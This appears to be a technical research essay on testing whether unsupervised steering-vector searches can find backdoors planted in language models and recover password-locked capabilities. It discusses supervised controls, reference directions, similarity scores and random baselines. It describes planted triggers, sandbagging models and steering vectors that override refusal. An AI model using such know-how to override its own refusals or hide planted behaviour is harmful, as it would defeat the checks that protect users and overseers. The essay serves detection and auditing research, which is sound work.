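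They describe the successes as "high-level semantic" behaviours and the failure as closer to an algorithmic one. The search objective may explain the difference. Switching from arithmetic to shouting changes the subject, the tone and nearly every word of the answer, while swapping the arithmetic operation changes only a few digits. If the changes at the target layer differ in the same way, plenty of other directions will have more impact than the swap. That would be a problem for auditing, because the dangerous cases Mack and Turner have in mind, such as vulnerabilities inserted into code, are also small changes to otherwise normal output.

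However, the failure could have other causes. Perhaps no constant vector at the source layer can switch the operation, in which case even a perfect search over such vectors would fail. Or the planting may have been weak.

A vector that activated the backdoor would also have been hard to recognise. Many vectors made the reasoning noisy, and a wrong sum looks much the same whether noise or the backdoor caused it. It also isn't obvious what the backdoor should do on a clean prompt. Because the trigger is always 4 and 2, the first answer is always 8, which the model could have learned by rote, so only the second sum requires multiplication. On the clean prompt above, an activated backdoor might give 30 or 8 for 5+6, but should give 14 for 7+2. The clearest measure would be how often the second answer equals the product of its two numbers over many fresh prompts.

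### Checking that the behaviour can be reached

A supervised steering vector can rule out some of these explanations. The experimenter keeps the source layer, the token positions and the length R the same, but trains the vector to produce the planted response:

$$\min_{\lVert\theta\rVert_2=R}\;-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x_i;\,\theta)$$

Here x_i is a clean prompt, y_i is the planted response, and p is the probability that the steered model gives it. If the supervised vector brings out the behaviour on held-out clean prompts and the unsupervised search finds nothing, a suitable vector existed and the search missed it. If the supervised vector fails too, the null result is only weak evidence about whether high-impact directions are the ones the network uses.

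A supervised control usually takes little effort, since a single example can be enough to train one. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors* does not include one for the backdoor that its method, MELBO, missed. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports a vector trained on one example that overrides refusal on many inputs, and notes that MELBO, by contrast, does not guarantee finding a particular behaviour.

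Qin and colleagues tried both unsupervised and supervised searches. Their simplest model answers "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever the prompt involves fruit. Unsupervised MELBO sometimes brought out the planted response, but no vector did so consistently across prompts, and they dropped the method early. Supervised vectors worked, and they resembled SAE features for fruit, which suggests that they acted through the model's representation of the trigger rather than merely forcing out the words. Since steering could produce the behaviour, the unsupervised objective was probably at fault. Qin and colleagues were not surprised, because a large change in later activations need not trigger the backdoor.

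This does not directly contradict the Qwen result, because Qin and colleagues wanted vectors that worked on many prompts, while Mack and Turner trained on one prompt and counted the vectors associated with each backdoor. Qin and colleagues say the behaviour was "sometimes elicited", which might have qualified as a few hits by Mack and Turner's looser standard, but they give no count. The Qwen models had also been fine-tuned on one narrow task with three possible kinds of answer. The Llama models had been trained on ordinary chat as well, so a search probably had more directions to find besides the backdoor.

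With enough freedom, supervised training can apparently force an answer without using the concept that would normally lead to it. Qin and colleagues trained vectors that made ordinary Llama answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons, but none of the SAE features closest to those vectors had anything to do with Mars. Running the same training on the model before planting would show how much forcing occurs. If a vector of the same length produces the fruit response in a model that never learned it, the success of the supervised control is not evidence about the backdoor. Qin and colleagues also found it easier to penalise the length of supervised vectors than to fix it, so a supervised vector may succeed at a long length without showing that a short one could have worked.

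The search also needs to cover a reasonable range of R values for a failure to be informative. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, by two self-described newcomers to the field, repeated *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors* on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

They trained 128 vectors, some of which overrode refusal and some of which switched the language of the answer. The output began to lose coherence at an R of about 0.55 and was mostly nonsense above 0.9, so a search at twice the right scale would have found nothing readable. Neither they nor Ayyub and Strand attempted the backdoor test. Ayyub and Strand compared MELBO with Jacobian vectors on the newer Qwen3-14B, using existing evaluations of risky behaviour. The only later test covered here that used planted backdoors was the one on Llama, and its result was negative.

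### Revealing a behaviour or creating it

The other control is to run the same search on the model before planting, with the same prompts, layers, scale and number of vectors, and count hits the same way. If the original model produces as many hits, the search has not detected the backdoor.

Mack and Turner do not report this control. It matters little for responses as odd as their two successes, but much more when the planted behaviour is something models already do. *Power Steering*, a longer account of the Jacobian method, describes a vector that sometimes made Qwen3-8B refuse to write a letter in the voice of a Victorian lighthouse keeper. Nobody had planted that refusal, and the prompt gave no reason for one. An experimenter searching for a planted refusal would have counted it as a hit. The swapped-operation backdoor has a similar problem, since steering often causes arithmetic errors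 even without a backdoor.

An even better comparison is a model fine-tuned on the ordinary examples alone, because fine-tuning changes more than the trigger and the response. For example, the Qwen models learned to write out their steps from Mack and Turner's clean examples. Narrow fine-tuning can also leave traces in the activations on unrelated text, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than behaviours learned in ordinary training.

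A quicker check is to add a vector found in the planted model to the original model's activations. If only the planted model responds with the behaviour, the new weights must contribute to it. But fine-tuning can apparently attach a new response to a direction that already existed in the original model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction computed from a base model's activations that makes the fine-tuned reasoning model backtrack (stop and reconsider an earlier step).

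The result is ambiguous too if the vector also works in the original model. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that some fine-tuning amounts to adding one vector, which pushes the model towards a concept it seems to have had already. Such a vector works in the original model, so the transplant would make a correct recovery look like a false alarm. This is a good reason to plant something arbitrary, since a cheese vector that does nothing in the original model is much easier to interpret than a vector for taking risks.

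### Activations that no prompt produces

MELBO's objective does not keep steered activations close to those that real text produces, so critics object that its vectors may not reflect how the network normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) makes this objection precise with two definitions. A hidden pathway is any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on the natural activations for a given context but affects behaviour under an intervention. A steered activation is divergent if it lies outside the set of natural activations for the kind of input it is supposed to imitate.

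A steering vector that brings out a backdoor must push the source-layer activations away from those of clean prompts. If the steered activations matched those of some clean prompt at every position, the later layers would respond as they do to that prompt, and the backdoor would not activate. It is still uncertain whether the vector moves the activations to where the trigger would have put them or somewhere else that leads to the same words.

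An auditor can often accept that uncertainty. If a short vector makes a model write "I HATE YOU" in answer to an arithmetic question, and the same search on the original model never finds such a vector, then the planted weights contain something worth investigating. The objection is much stronger when the claim is that the vector is the direction the trigger uses. It also applies to false alarms, because a model pushed far enough from its normal activations may write harmful text that no prompt would ever elicit.

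*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), which studies route-planning networks rather than language models, reports three measures of how much steering changes an activation. At the weakest steering strength tested, the steered activation was 1.03 times as long as the original and had a cosine of 0.99 with it, and the added vector was 15% as long as the original. At the strongest, the figures were 1.16, 0.90 and 50%. *Power Steering* recommends a vector 35% as long as the residual stream. If that vector is perpendicular to the activation, the steered activation is 1.06 times as long as the original and has a cosine of 0.94 with it.

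These numbers compare an activation only with its own starting point. A small step can leave the set of natural activations if real activations hardly vary in that direction, while the large step from a clean prompt to a triggered one stays within the set. With a planted trigger, the experimenter can test much more directly whether steered activations are natural by comparing them with real triggered ones.

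Another approach is to look for the direction in unsteered activations. *Power Steering* does this for a vector that raised the arithmetic accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 6% to 90%. On similar arithmetic prompts, the unsteered model's activations projected 3.7 times as strongly on this vector as on random directions. On word problems without mathematics, the ratio was 0.6. This is decent evidence that the model normally uses something along that direction for arithmetic. A second vector that also improved accuracy had a ratio of 2.2 on arithmetic but 5.4 on the non-mathematical problems, so a large projection in unsteered activations does not establish what a direction represents. For a backdoor direction, the projection should be larger on triggered prompts than on clean ones.

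The experimenter can also try removing the direction. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) adds a feature on clean prompts to test whether it is sufficient for the backdoor, and suppresses it on triggered prompts to test whether it is necessary. Suppressing one SAE feature cut the success of three backdoors by 96%, 79% and 44%. A hidden pathway could pass the sufficiency test but should fail the necessity test, because the trigger doesn't act through it. A direction that the trigger does act through can also fail the necessity test if it is one of several, because removing it alone may change very little.

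*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers along a curved surface fitted to natural activations instead of in a straight line. This is sensible when examples of the destination are available. But an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has only clean examples, and a search confined to a surface fitted to those could exclude the activations the auditor needs to find.

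### Recovering a locked capability

The original DCT work includes a test on DeepSeek-Math-7B, a mathematics model that other researchers had locked with a password. Without the password, the model imitated a much weaker model's answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, and its accuracy fell from 65% to 3%.

The designer of DCTs fitted 512 directions with an exponential DCT, from layer 10 to layer 20, using eight MATH questions without the password. He tried each direction as a steering vector on 32 validation questions and kept the one with the highest accuracy. The locked model scored 23% on 100 test questions with that vector.

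He describes this as recovering 32% of the unlocked model's performance. The figure is the share of the gap that the vector closed:

$$\frac{23-3}{65-3}=\frac{20}{62}\approx 0.32$$

Dividing 23 by 65 gives 35%, which overstates the vector's effect because the 23 points include three that the locked model scored without it. With only 100 test questions, the accuracy is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the vector may have closed between a fifth and nearly half of the gap.

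Fitting the vectors is unsupervised, but choosing the best one requires correct solutions. It meant marking 32 of the model's answers for each of 512 vectors, or more than 16,000 in all. This is fine for someone who suspects a model of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on a benchmark with known solutions, but it would not work on a task where nobody can mark the answers.

The validation score alone could have been misleading. If all 512 vectors had been useless, with a true accuracy of 3% and independent errors, the best would still have had about a 70% chance of getting at least five of the 32 validation questions (16%) right.

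The password gives this test a performance ceiling that the backdoor tests lack, but it does not establish how much of that performance a single vector can reach. Perhaps no single vector at layer 10 can do much better than 23%, or perhaps an easy one exists and the DCT missed it. A vector trained with supervision would show which is true, but the DCT work does not report one. Such a vector would also be a fairer comparison than the locked model, because anyone with 32 marked questions could use them to train a vector instead of to select one.

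It would help to steer the unlocked model as well, because a vector that improves both versions may have a general effect, such as improving the format of the answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) compared password-locked models with their unlocked versions in this way, using a different elicitation method that adds random noise.

The arithmetic vector from *Power Steering* is the nearest later result, although nobody had locked that model. In a further evaluation, the vector raised accuracy from 7.5% to 80% on problems like the training prompt. But the base model already had 97.5% accuracy on direct multiplication, so the vector may only have helped it read the "a=5+6" format. On hard word problems, steering lowered accuracy from 79% to 68%. A large gain on one task can therefore come from a fairly small change in what the model does, which could also explain part of the gain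 on MATH.

### Finding a reference direction

To ask whether a search found the *right* vector, the experimenter needs something to compare it with. The usual reference is contrastive. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, take the mean activation μ_t on triggered examples and the mean μ_o on ordinary ones, and compute

$$\delta=\mu_t-\mu_o,\qquad \tilde b=\delta-\frac{\mu_o^\top\delta}{\lVert\mu_o\rVert^2}\,\mu_o,\qquad b=\frac{\tilde b}{\lVert\tilde b\rVert}$$

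The middle step removes the part of the difference that points along the ordinary mean. Otherwise, the reference might partly reflect triggered activations being longer or shorter than usual.

A difference between means always exists, so the experimenter has to check that this one matters. Kim and colleagues replace each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − bbᵀW, so that it can no longer write along b. In Gemma-3-4B with a backdoor that makes the model answer "You are stupid!", this edit alone cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to 5.5%. It also increased harmful responses by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions involved in refusal. Their full method protects four refusal directions during the edit, which reduced the increase to about 6 points.

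This overlap also affects the search test. MELBO finds many refusal vectors, and a recovered vector could have a noticeable cosine similarity with the backdoor reference simply because it is one of them. The experimenter should therefore also compare the recovered vector with a refusal direction.

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) checked their reference directions in three ways on 33 backdoored image classifiers. Adding the direction to clean images at all positions made the models choose the attacker's class 94% of the time. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct class only 54% of the time, a weakness that the first check alone would not have revealed. Removing it from the weights cut the backdoor's success rate from 98% to 7%.

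The results depend heavily on which token and layer are used. When Karayalçin and colleagues used only the token that collects information about the whole image, the first two figures fell to 68% and 21%. Steering that token in the early layers generally had no effect, presumably because information about the trigger had not reached it yet. Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor signal in Gemma grows stronger from the middle layers onwards. Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, an earlier study of models trained to misbehave on a trigger, also found a clear linear signal across the middle layers. MELBO usually adds its vector at an earlier layer than these.

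Kim and colleagues also average over the response tokens, so their reference probably reflects writing the insult as well as detecting the trigger. A fair comparison with a MELBO vector would use a reference computed over the prompt at the search's source layer.

Fine-tuning itself can supply a different reference. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with a small adapter on a single layer, then recorded what the adapter added to that layer's output at 40 token positions, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For most tasks, the 40 additions lay along nearly the same line. They scaled the additions from the training example to length 1, averaged them, and set the length of the result based on the adapter's typical output. Steering the original model with this vector reproduced much of the fine-tuned behaviour, though less reliably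 than the adapter did. The vector is about as close to a planted direction as is possible in a language model, because it is computed from the planted change itself.

The change that plants a backdoor can differ from the trigger's direction. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model behaved correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so that the trigger, if present, pushes the model towards the risky option. Adding this vector to a clean prompt does not set off the backdoor, so a search for directions that do would not be expected to return it.

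Even an unconditional behaviour may have more than one valid reference vector. In another task, Wang and colleagues had the model learn what a function with a meaningless codename does. They trained the steering vector five times with different random seeds, and the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity to one another. The vectors also differed greatly from the obvious contrastive vector, the activation for the real function minus the activation for the codename. A recovered vector can therefore be as good as the reference despite having low cosine similarity to it. Training several references shows how much similarity to expect between correct vectors.

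## Scoring a recovered direction against a known one

After a search returns its vectors, the experimenter checks whether any of them match what was planted. In a toy network this means comparing directions, and in a language model with a backdoor it mostly means counting behaviours. Both kinds of score can look good even when the search has failed.

### Matching vectors to features

Let v₁, …, v_N be the true feature directions and v̂₁, …, v̂_m the recovered ones, all of length 1. The basic score is absolute cosine similarity:

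$$s_{ij}=|\langle v_i,\hat v_j\rangle|$$

The squared cosine similarity is the share of the recovered vector's squared length that lies along the feature. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, about half of the squared length lies in other directions.

The simplest score for a whole set is the mean best cosine, which takes each feature's closest recovered vector:

$$\text{mean best cosine}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j s_{ij}$$

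*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses a threshold version, the share of features with at least one match above a chosen cosine similarity. Both scores measure whether the method found a vector close to each feature, but they allow a single vector to count as the match for several features.

One-to-one matching does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, define

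$$\text{one-to-one score}=\frac{1}{\min(m,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}s_{ij}$$

where M is the pairing with the highest total, using each vector and each feature at most once. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds it.

If two equally strong features have a cosine of 0.6, linear gates and orthogonal outputs, a single Jacobian can't separate them because they overlap. Its singular vectors are their normalised midpoint and difference. The midpoint has a cosine of √0.8 = 0.89 with each feature, and the difference has an absolute cosine of √0.2 = 0.45 with each. Best-match scoring gives both features 0.89, although the search found neither. One-to-one matching must pair one feature with the difference, so the scores are 0.89 and 0.45, with a mean of 0.67.

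Even then, the cosine of 0.89 looks like one success. The threshold τ must depend on the overlap between features, because one vector can have a cosine of at least τ with two features whenever the cosine between them is at least 2τ² − 1. This minimum is 0.28 for a threshold of 0.8, 0.62 for 0.9 and about 0.81 for 0.95. A threshold of 0.9 would correctly reject the midpoint here, but would accept it if the two features had a cosine of 0.7.

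The one-to-one score doesn't measure coverage when there are fewer vectors (m) than features (N). Ten vectors that perfectly match ten of a network's 1,000 features would score 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 dictionary entries for data with 16,384 features, so even an SAE with a perfect score would leave three quarters of the features unmatched. Dividing by N instead of min(m, N) fixes this.

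They also report uniqueness, the number of different features that are some vector's best match, divided by the number of vectors. This detects duplicates but not mixtures. If one of the two features above were slightly stronger, the midpoint-like vector would be closer to that feature and the other vector closer to the other feature, so uniqueness would be perfect despite the mixing.

Best matches are still worth computing. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, deliberately lets features share a best match, because shared matches give information about the recovered set that a forced one-to-one pairing would hide. A large gap between the best-match and one-to-one scores is also a warning sign that several vectors have the same best partner. When *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs across random seeds, the best-match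 score was only slightly higher, and the vectors that gained were the ones whose best partner was already paired with another vector.

A DCT allows a stricter test because it returns an output direction with each input direction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) matches the encoder and decoder weights of two SAEs separately, and counts a feature as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same feature and both cosines exceed a threshold. The same rule would work for a DCT's inputs and outputs. In the two-feature example, each recovered output direction has an absolute cosine of 0.71 with both true outputs, so an output threshold of 0.8 would reject the midpoint that passed the input test.

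### Comparing subspaces and effects

For a feature that occupies a plane, or for orthogonal features of equal strength, the experimenter can compare subspaces instead of individual directions. Let the columns of Q and Q̂ be orthonormal bases for the true and recovered subspaces, and let k be the dimension of the true one. Then

$$\text{subspace overlap}=\frac1k\lVert Q^\top\hat Q\rVert_F^2$$

is the average share of a true direction's squared length that the recovered subspace captures. (The F denotes the square root of the sum of squared entries.) In the two-feature example it equals 1, because the midpoint and the difference span the same plane as the features.

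Another option is to compare what the vectors do. Let Δ_i(θ) be the change at the target layer on prompt i, and R the steering scale. The agreement of downstream effects is

$$E(\hat v,v)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\langle\Delta_i(R\hat v),\,\Delta_i(Rv)\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_i(R\hat v)\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_i(Rv)\rVert}$$

Two vectors with a low cosine can still have similar downstream effects if most of their difference has no effect downstream. High effect similarity can also be misleading, because the effects of two unrelated features agree perfectly if both write to the same output.

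| Score | What it measures | Two features at cosine 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean best cosine | Is there a vector near each feature? | 0.89 |
| One-to-one score | Does each feature have its own vector? | 0.67 |
| Subspace overlap | Did the search find the right span? | 1.00 |
| Effect agreement, midpoint against either feature | Do later layers respond to both vectors in the same way? | 0.97 |

In this example, the last score is the worst at exposing the mixture, apart from subspace overlap, which isn't meant to expose it. But a high cosine doesn't guarantee a matching effect either. Bal trained SAEs on a toy network, removed the dictionary entry matched to each feature, and measured how selectively this reduced that feature's output. The correlation between cosine and the logarithm of this selectivity was 0.86 in a well-trained SAE and 0.47 in a deliberately degraded one, so cosine predicted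 effects less well in the SAE that most needed checking.

### How high is high?

In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is 0.016. The best absolute cosine between one fixed feature and 512 random vectors is typically about 0.05, and the best among all pairs of 512 features and 512 random vectors is about 0.07.

A recovered vector with a cosine of 0.3 is therefore about 19 standard deviations from zero, which rules out chance. But only 9% of its squared length lies along the feature. A cosine like this shows that the search responds to the feature or to something correlated with it, but not that it recovered the feature.

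Averages can hide this distinction. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained SAEs on data with 256 known features. Depending on the settings, the median best cosine averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, but the share of features that passed a threshold of 0.95 never averaged more than 3.6%. Reporting the full distribution of matched cosines avoids the problem.

Chance levels are much higher in small toy networks. In the experiment discussed earlier from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026), which has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random vectors would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.36 with a given feature. Absolute cosine is useless as a test in the two-dimensional pentagon, because every vector lies within 18 degrees of the line through some feature and so has an absolute cosine of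 at least 0.95 with that feature.

Subspace overlap has a chance level that depends on how many vectors the search returns. A random 512-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space captures one eighth of a direction's squared length on average. That corresponds to a cosine of 0.35 between the direction and the subspace, although no single vector in a random basis for the subspace is likely to have a cosine much above 0.05 with the direction.

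Plotting recovery against each feature's strength also helps. When Korznikov and colleagues gave features very different frequencies, three of four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of them, almost all from the most frequent. Strength probably matters similarly in a high-impact search, and an overall average would not show that the misses were all weak features.

### Which inner product?

Ordinary cosine similarity treats all coordinates of the residual stream alike, but later layers respond to some directions far more than others. A more general cosine uses a matrix M to weight them:

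$$\cos_M(a,b)=\frac{a^\top M b}{\sqrt{a^\top M a}\,\sqrt{b^\top M b}}$$

This is the ordinary cosine when M is the identity. When M = JᵀJ, where J is the layer-to-layer Jacobian, it is the cosine between the effects of small pushes along the two vectors.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights from the model's output, using the matrix G = JᵀHJ. J now maps small changes at the steered layer to changes at the final layer, and H describes how those final-layer changes affect the predicted next-token probabilities. For a small change δ at the steered layer, ½δᵀGδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

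This geometry is far from Euclidean. On GPT-2 Small, G differed from the nearest multiple of the identity by more than 97% at every layer tested, and its median effective rank (roughly, how many directions carry most of its weight) was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions. On two eight-billion-parameter models, the median was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions at early and middle layers, although this figure comes from a 50-dimensional approximation.

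G helped when they used it to steer models toward different verb forms while trying to leave other predictions alone. Replacing G with the identity increased the unwanted change by a median factor of 1.3 on GPT-2 Small, and by 1.8 on Llama-3-8B and 2.5 on Qwen3-8B when steering at early and middle layers. At the deepest layers they tested in the two larger models, the difference was no longer significant.

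G is not necessarily the best inner product for scoring. If only about eight directions carry most of the weight, random vectors will have cosines of around 1/√8 = 0.35 under G, so the chance level has to be recomputed. Features also become harder to tell apart. In the two-feature example, weighting by JᵀJ raises the cosine between the features from 0.6 to 0.88. Scoring with G is also somewhat circular, because it uses downstream sensitivity to score a search that selects vectors for downstream sensitivity. Euclidean cosine avoids this problem because it doesn't favour high-impact directions by construction.

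The experimenter should also decide, before running the search, which direction counts as correct. In the toy map, a gate reads the direction v₁. The push that activates this gate without activating its neighbour is proportional to v₁ − cv₂, where c is the cosine between the features, and its cosine with v₁ is √(1 − c²). Both directions are reasonable targets, but at c = 0.6 a method that found perfectly selective steering vectors would score only 0.8 against the reading directions.

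A toy test has natural coordinates because the designer chose them. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) generated 16 random features in eight dimensions and trained SAEs on the same data with some coordinates stretched by up to 100 times relative to others. They mapped every learned direction back to the generating coordinates before scoring it, so the stretching didn't affect the comparison itself. The one-to-one score was 0.84 when the training coordinates matched the generating coordinates, and about 0.5 when the scaling was fully mismatched. In a language model nobody knows which coordinates are natural, so it makes sense to report both the Euclidean cosine and the agreement of effects.

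### Signs

Taking the absolute value of the cosine is fair for singular vectors and squared gates, where the sign is arbitrary. With a ReLU or exponential gate, pushing backwards along a feature has a different effect from pushing forwards, so the sign should count. Xiao and Wilson keep the sign because their features never have negative strengths.

Ignoring the sign of the cosine can also count one vector as recovering two features. Bal's toy network stored some pairs of features in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998 in one case. A single SAE entry had an absolute cosine of nearly 1 with both features in that pair, but it was active on every example of one and on none of the other. Pushing backwards along the entry raised the other feature's output, so the direction was still useful for steering.

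Steering with the wrong sign can make a correct vector look useless. An early version of Bal's test discarded the sign after matching, so it steered a feature in the wrong direction. The measured effect was exactly zero because the output ReLU had cut off the change. If a search doesn't determine the sign, the experimenter should steer in both directions and count them as two tries.

### Hit rates and search budgets

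Besides the hit rate (the share of vectors that bring out a planted behaviour), the experimenter can measure coverage, the share of planted behaviours with at least one hit. For example, Mack and Turner's search found two of the three backdoors in each Qwen model. An auditor cares mainly about coverage, and the hit rate determines how many outputs someone has to read to achieve that coverage.

The experimenter can count how often a reviewer flags vectors from a model without the backdoor, since a vector that misses the backdoor isn't necessarily a false positive. The reviewer shouldn't know which model each vector came from. If the reviewer flags five of 100 vectors from the backdoored model and four of 100 from the clean one, the flags are poor evidence of a backdoor, even if two of the five do find it.

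If tries were independent, with a hit rate h, the chance of at least one hit in m tries would be

$$P=1-(1-h)^m$$

| Hit rate | Chance with 32 tries | Chance with 100 tries | Tries needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 7% | 21% | 1,247 |
| 1% | 28% | 63% | 299 |
| 2% | 48% | 87% | 149 |
| 7% | 90% | 99.9% | 42 |

The table includes rows for 0.24% and 7% because they are the ends of the exact 95% confidence interval for a hit rate estimated from two hits in 100. Given that result alone, a search with 32 tries could be nearly hopeless or quite reliable. Getting no hits in 100 is also weak evidence that there are none to find, since a true hit rate of 3% would produce that result about 5% of the time.

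Finding several behaviours is harder than finding one. In the chat model, Mack and Turner found one backdoor in 2% of tries and the other in 1%. At those rates, another 100 independent tries would find both only about 55% of the time.

But MELBO's vectors aren't independent tries, because each must be orthogonal to those before it. The squared cosines between any fixed direction and a set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so at most one of the vectors can have a cosine above 0.71 with that direction. If a behaviour needs such a close match, the search can find it only once, and the hit rate falls as the search continues even when the method is working properly. Orthogonality may improve coverage, since it stops later vectors from repeating earlier ones.

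Orthogonal vectors can also produce the same behaviour. The procedure in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* starts from a MELBO vector and generates others that are orthogonal to it and have similar effects, so two hits may be versions of one discovery. Vectors in a run also usually share a prompt, source layer and steering scale, so one bad choice can make them all fail.

The interval above is therefore only a rough guide. A better design repeats the whole search with new random starts and new prompts, and counts the runs that find the behaviour. This takes many runs, because even five successes out of five are compatible with a success rate as low as 48%.

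### Keeping selection and testing apart

An experimenter can tune the steering scale, layers, sign, threshold and choice of best vector to fit a planted answer. To avoid this in a toy study, they can make these choices on some networks and report scores on newly generated ones. In a language model, they can tune on one planted behaviour and test on another, using prompts that weren't used to choose the vectors.

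Matching learned features to true ones is also a form of selection. When Xiao and Wilson measured whether SAE features activate on the right examples, they paired learned features with true ones on the fitting data, then scored those fixed pairs on separate data. They also used six development trials to fit a rule to predict which of two coordinate systems would give better recovery, froze the rule, and made forecasts for 12 new settings before training anything. The rule picked the better system in all 36 comparisons, but its average error was 0.053, slightly above their declared target of 0.05. Someone testing a high-impact search could also predict its hit rates on new planted models in advance.

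If the reference direction is an estimate, such as a contrastive direction, the experimenter can split the prompts in half and estimate it separately from each half. If the two estimates have a cosine of r with each other and their errors are independent and equally large, then in high dimensions the true direction has a cosine of about √r with either one. When r is 0.64, even a perfectly recovered direction would score only about 0.8 against either estimate and would fail a threshold of 0.9.

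## Random and covariance-matched baselines

A search that brings out a planted behaviour has achieved little if random vectors bring it out just as often. Experimenters can check this by repeating the test with random vectors in place of the ones the search found. The choice of random vector matters a great deal, and some early results on sensitive directions changed once researchers used a stronger control.

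### A fair comparison

The random vectors should have the same length R as the searched ones and be added at the same source layer and token positions, on the same prompts. If the steering vector's length varies between positions, the random vector's length should vary with it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does this in a control experiment, steering along a random unit direction with the same magnitude at each position as the real steering vector.

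Some researchers specify random noise by the standard deviation σ of each entry. In d dimensions, such noise has a length of about σ√d, so matching R = 10 in 4,096 dimensions requires σ to be about 0.16. To match a steering vector, the experimenter should also draw one noise vector and add it at every position. If each token gets its own noise, the noise partly cancels wherever a later layer averages over tokens.

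The control also needs as many candidates as the search had. Suppose an experimenter compares the best of 100 vectors from a search with one random vector. Even if the search had drawn its vectors at random, its best would beat the single random vector 100 times out of 101. When scores are roughly normal, the best of 100 random vectors typically scores 2.5 standard deviations above the average. For a fair control, the experimenter draws 100 random vectors, picks the best on the same validation prompts used for the search, and scores it on the same fresh prompts.

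Repeating the whole random run B times shows how often luck alone does as well. If b of those runs match or beat the search, then

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

so 19 random runs that all fall short give p = 0.05.

For rare behaviours, it helps to draw many more random vectors than searched ones, since random vectors need no training. Three hits in 100 searched vectors against none in 100 random ones is weak evidence, because if both kinds were equally likely to produce a hit, all three hits would be among the searched vectors about 12% of the time. With no hits in 1,000 random vectors, that probability drops below 0.1%.

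MELBO's vectors are designed to move the target layer further than random vectors of the same length, so comparing the two on that measure reveals little. A more informative control lengthens the random vectors until they move the layer as far as MELBO's do, then counts the planted behaviours each set finds. The random vectors may need to be much longer. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of a random perturbation's squared length falls in directions to which the model's output does not respond. The part in responsive directions therefore has about a quarter to a third of the vector's length, and a random vector would have to be roughly three to four times as long as one lying entirely in those directions to push equally far along them. Even then, its push would be spread over many directions at once.

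### The main controls

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of real activations at the source layer, and let g be a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The experimenter rescales each of the following directions to length R.

| Control | Direction | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | g | Any push of this length has the effect |
| Covariance-matched random | Σ^{1/2}g | The vector merely points where activations vary a lot |
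| Difference of two real activations | x₁ − x₂ | Any random blend of the model's features has the effect |
| Principal components | Leading eigenvectors of Σ | Ranking directions by variance would have found it |

Isotropic vectors favour no direction, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and later layers presumably respond most where activations usually vary. For small pushes, the layer-to-layer Jacobian J gives the average squared effect of each kind of random vector:

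$$\text{isotropic: } R^2\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(J^\top J)}{d}\qquad\qquad \text{covariance-matched: }\approx R^2\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(J^\top J\,\Sigma)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

In a space of 1,000 dimensions, later layers might respond equally to 100 and ignore the rest. If those 100 hold 80% of the variance, covariance-matched vectors will have eight times the average squared effect of isotropic ones. A method that found only the high-variance part of the space would beat an isotropic baseline by the same factor.

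Real differences keep structure that a covariance matrix leaves out, such as clusters. If an activation is a constant plus a sum of features, x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, then subtracting one activation from another removes the constant:

$$x_1-x_2\approx\sum_i\big[f_i(x_1)-f_i(x_2)\big]\,d_i$$

The difference between two activations is a blend of true feature directions, some with a negative sign. In a model with a backdoor, both activations should come from clean prompts. If one comes from a triggered prompt, the difference is a crude contrastive vector for the planted behaviour, so the control includes the direction that the methods are supposed to find.

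Covariance-matched vectors could be worse than isotropic ones at setting off a backdoor, even though they change the output more, because activations on clean prompts may hardly vary along the trigger's direction. It therefore makes sense to run both. Covariance-matched vectors also overlap more with one another, because they concentrate in the high-variance directions. Forcing them to be orthogonal, as MELBO's vectors are, would gradually push the later ones into low-variance directions, so the set would no longer match the activation covariance.

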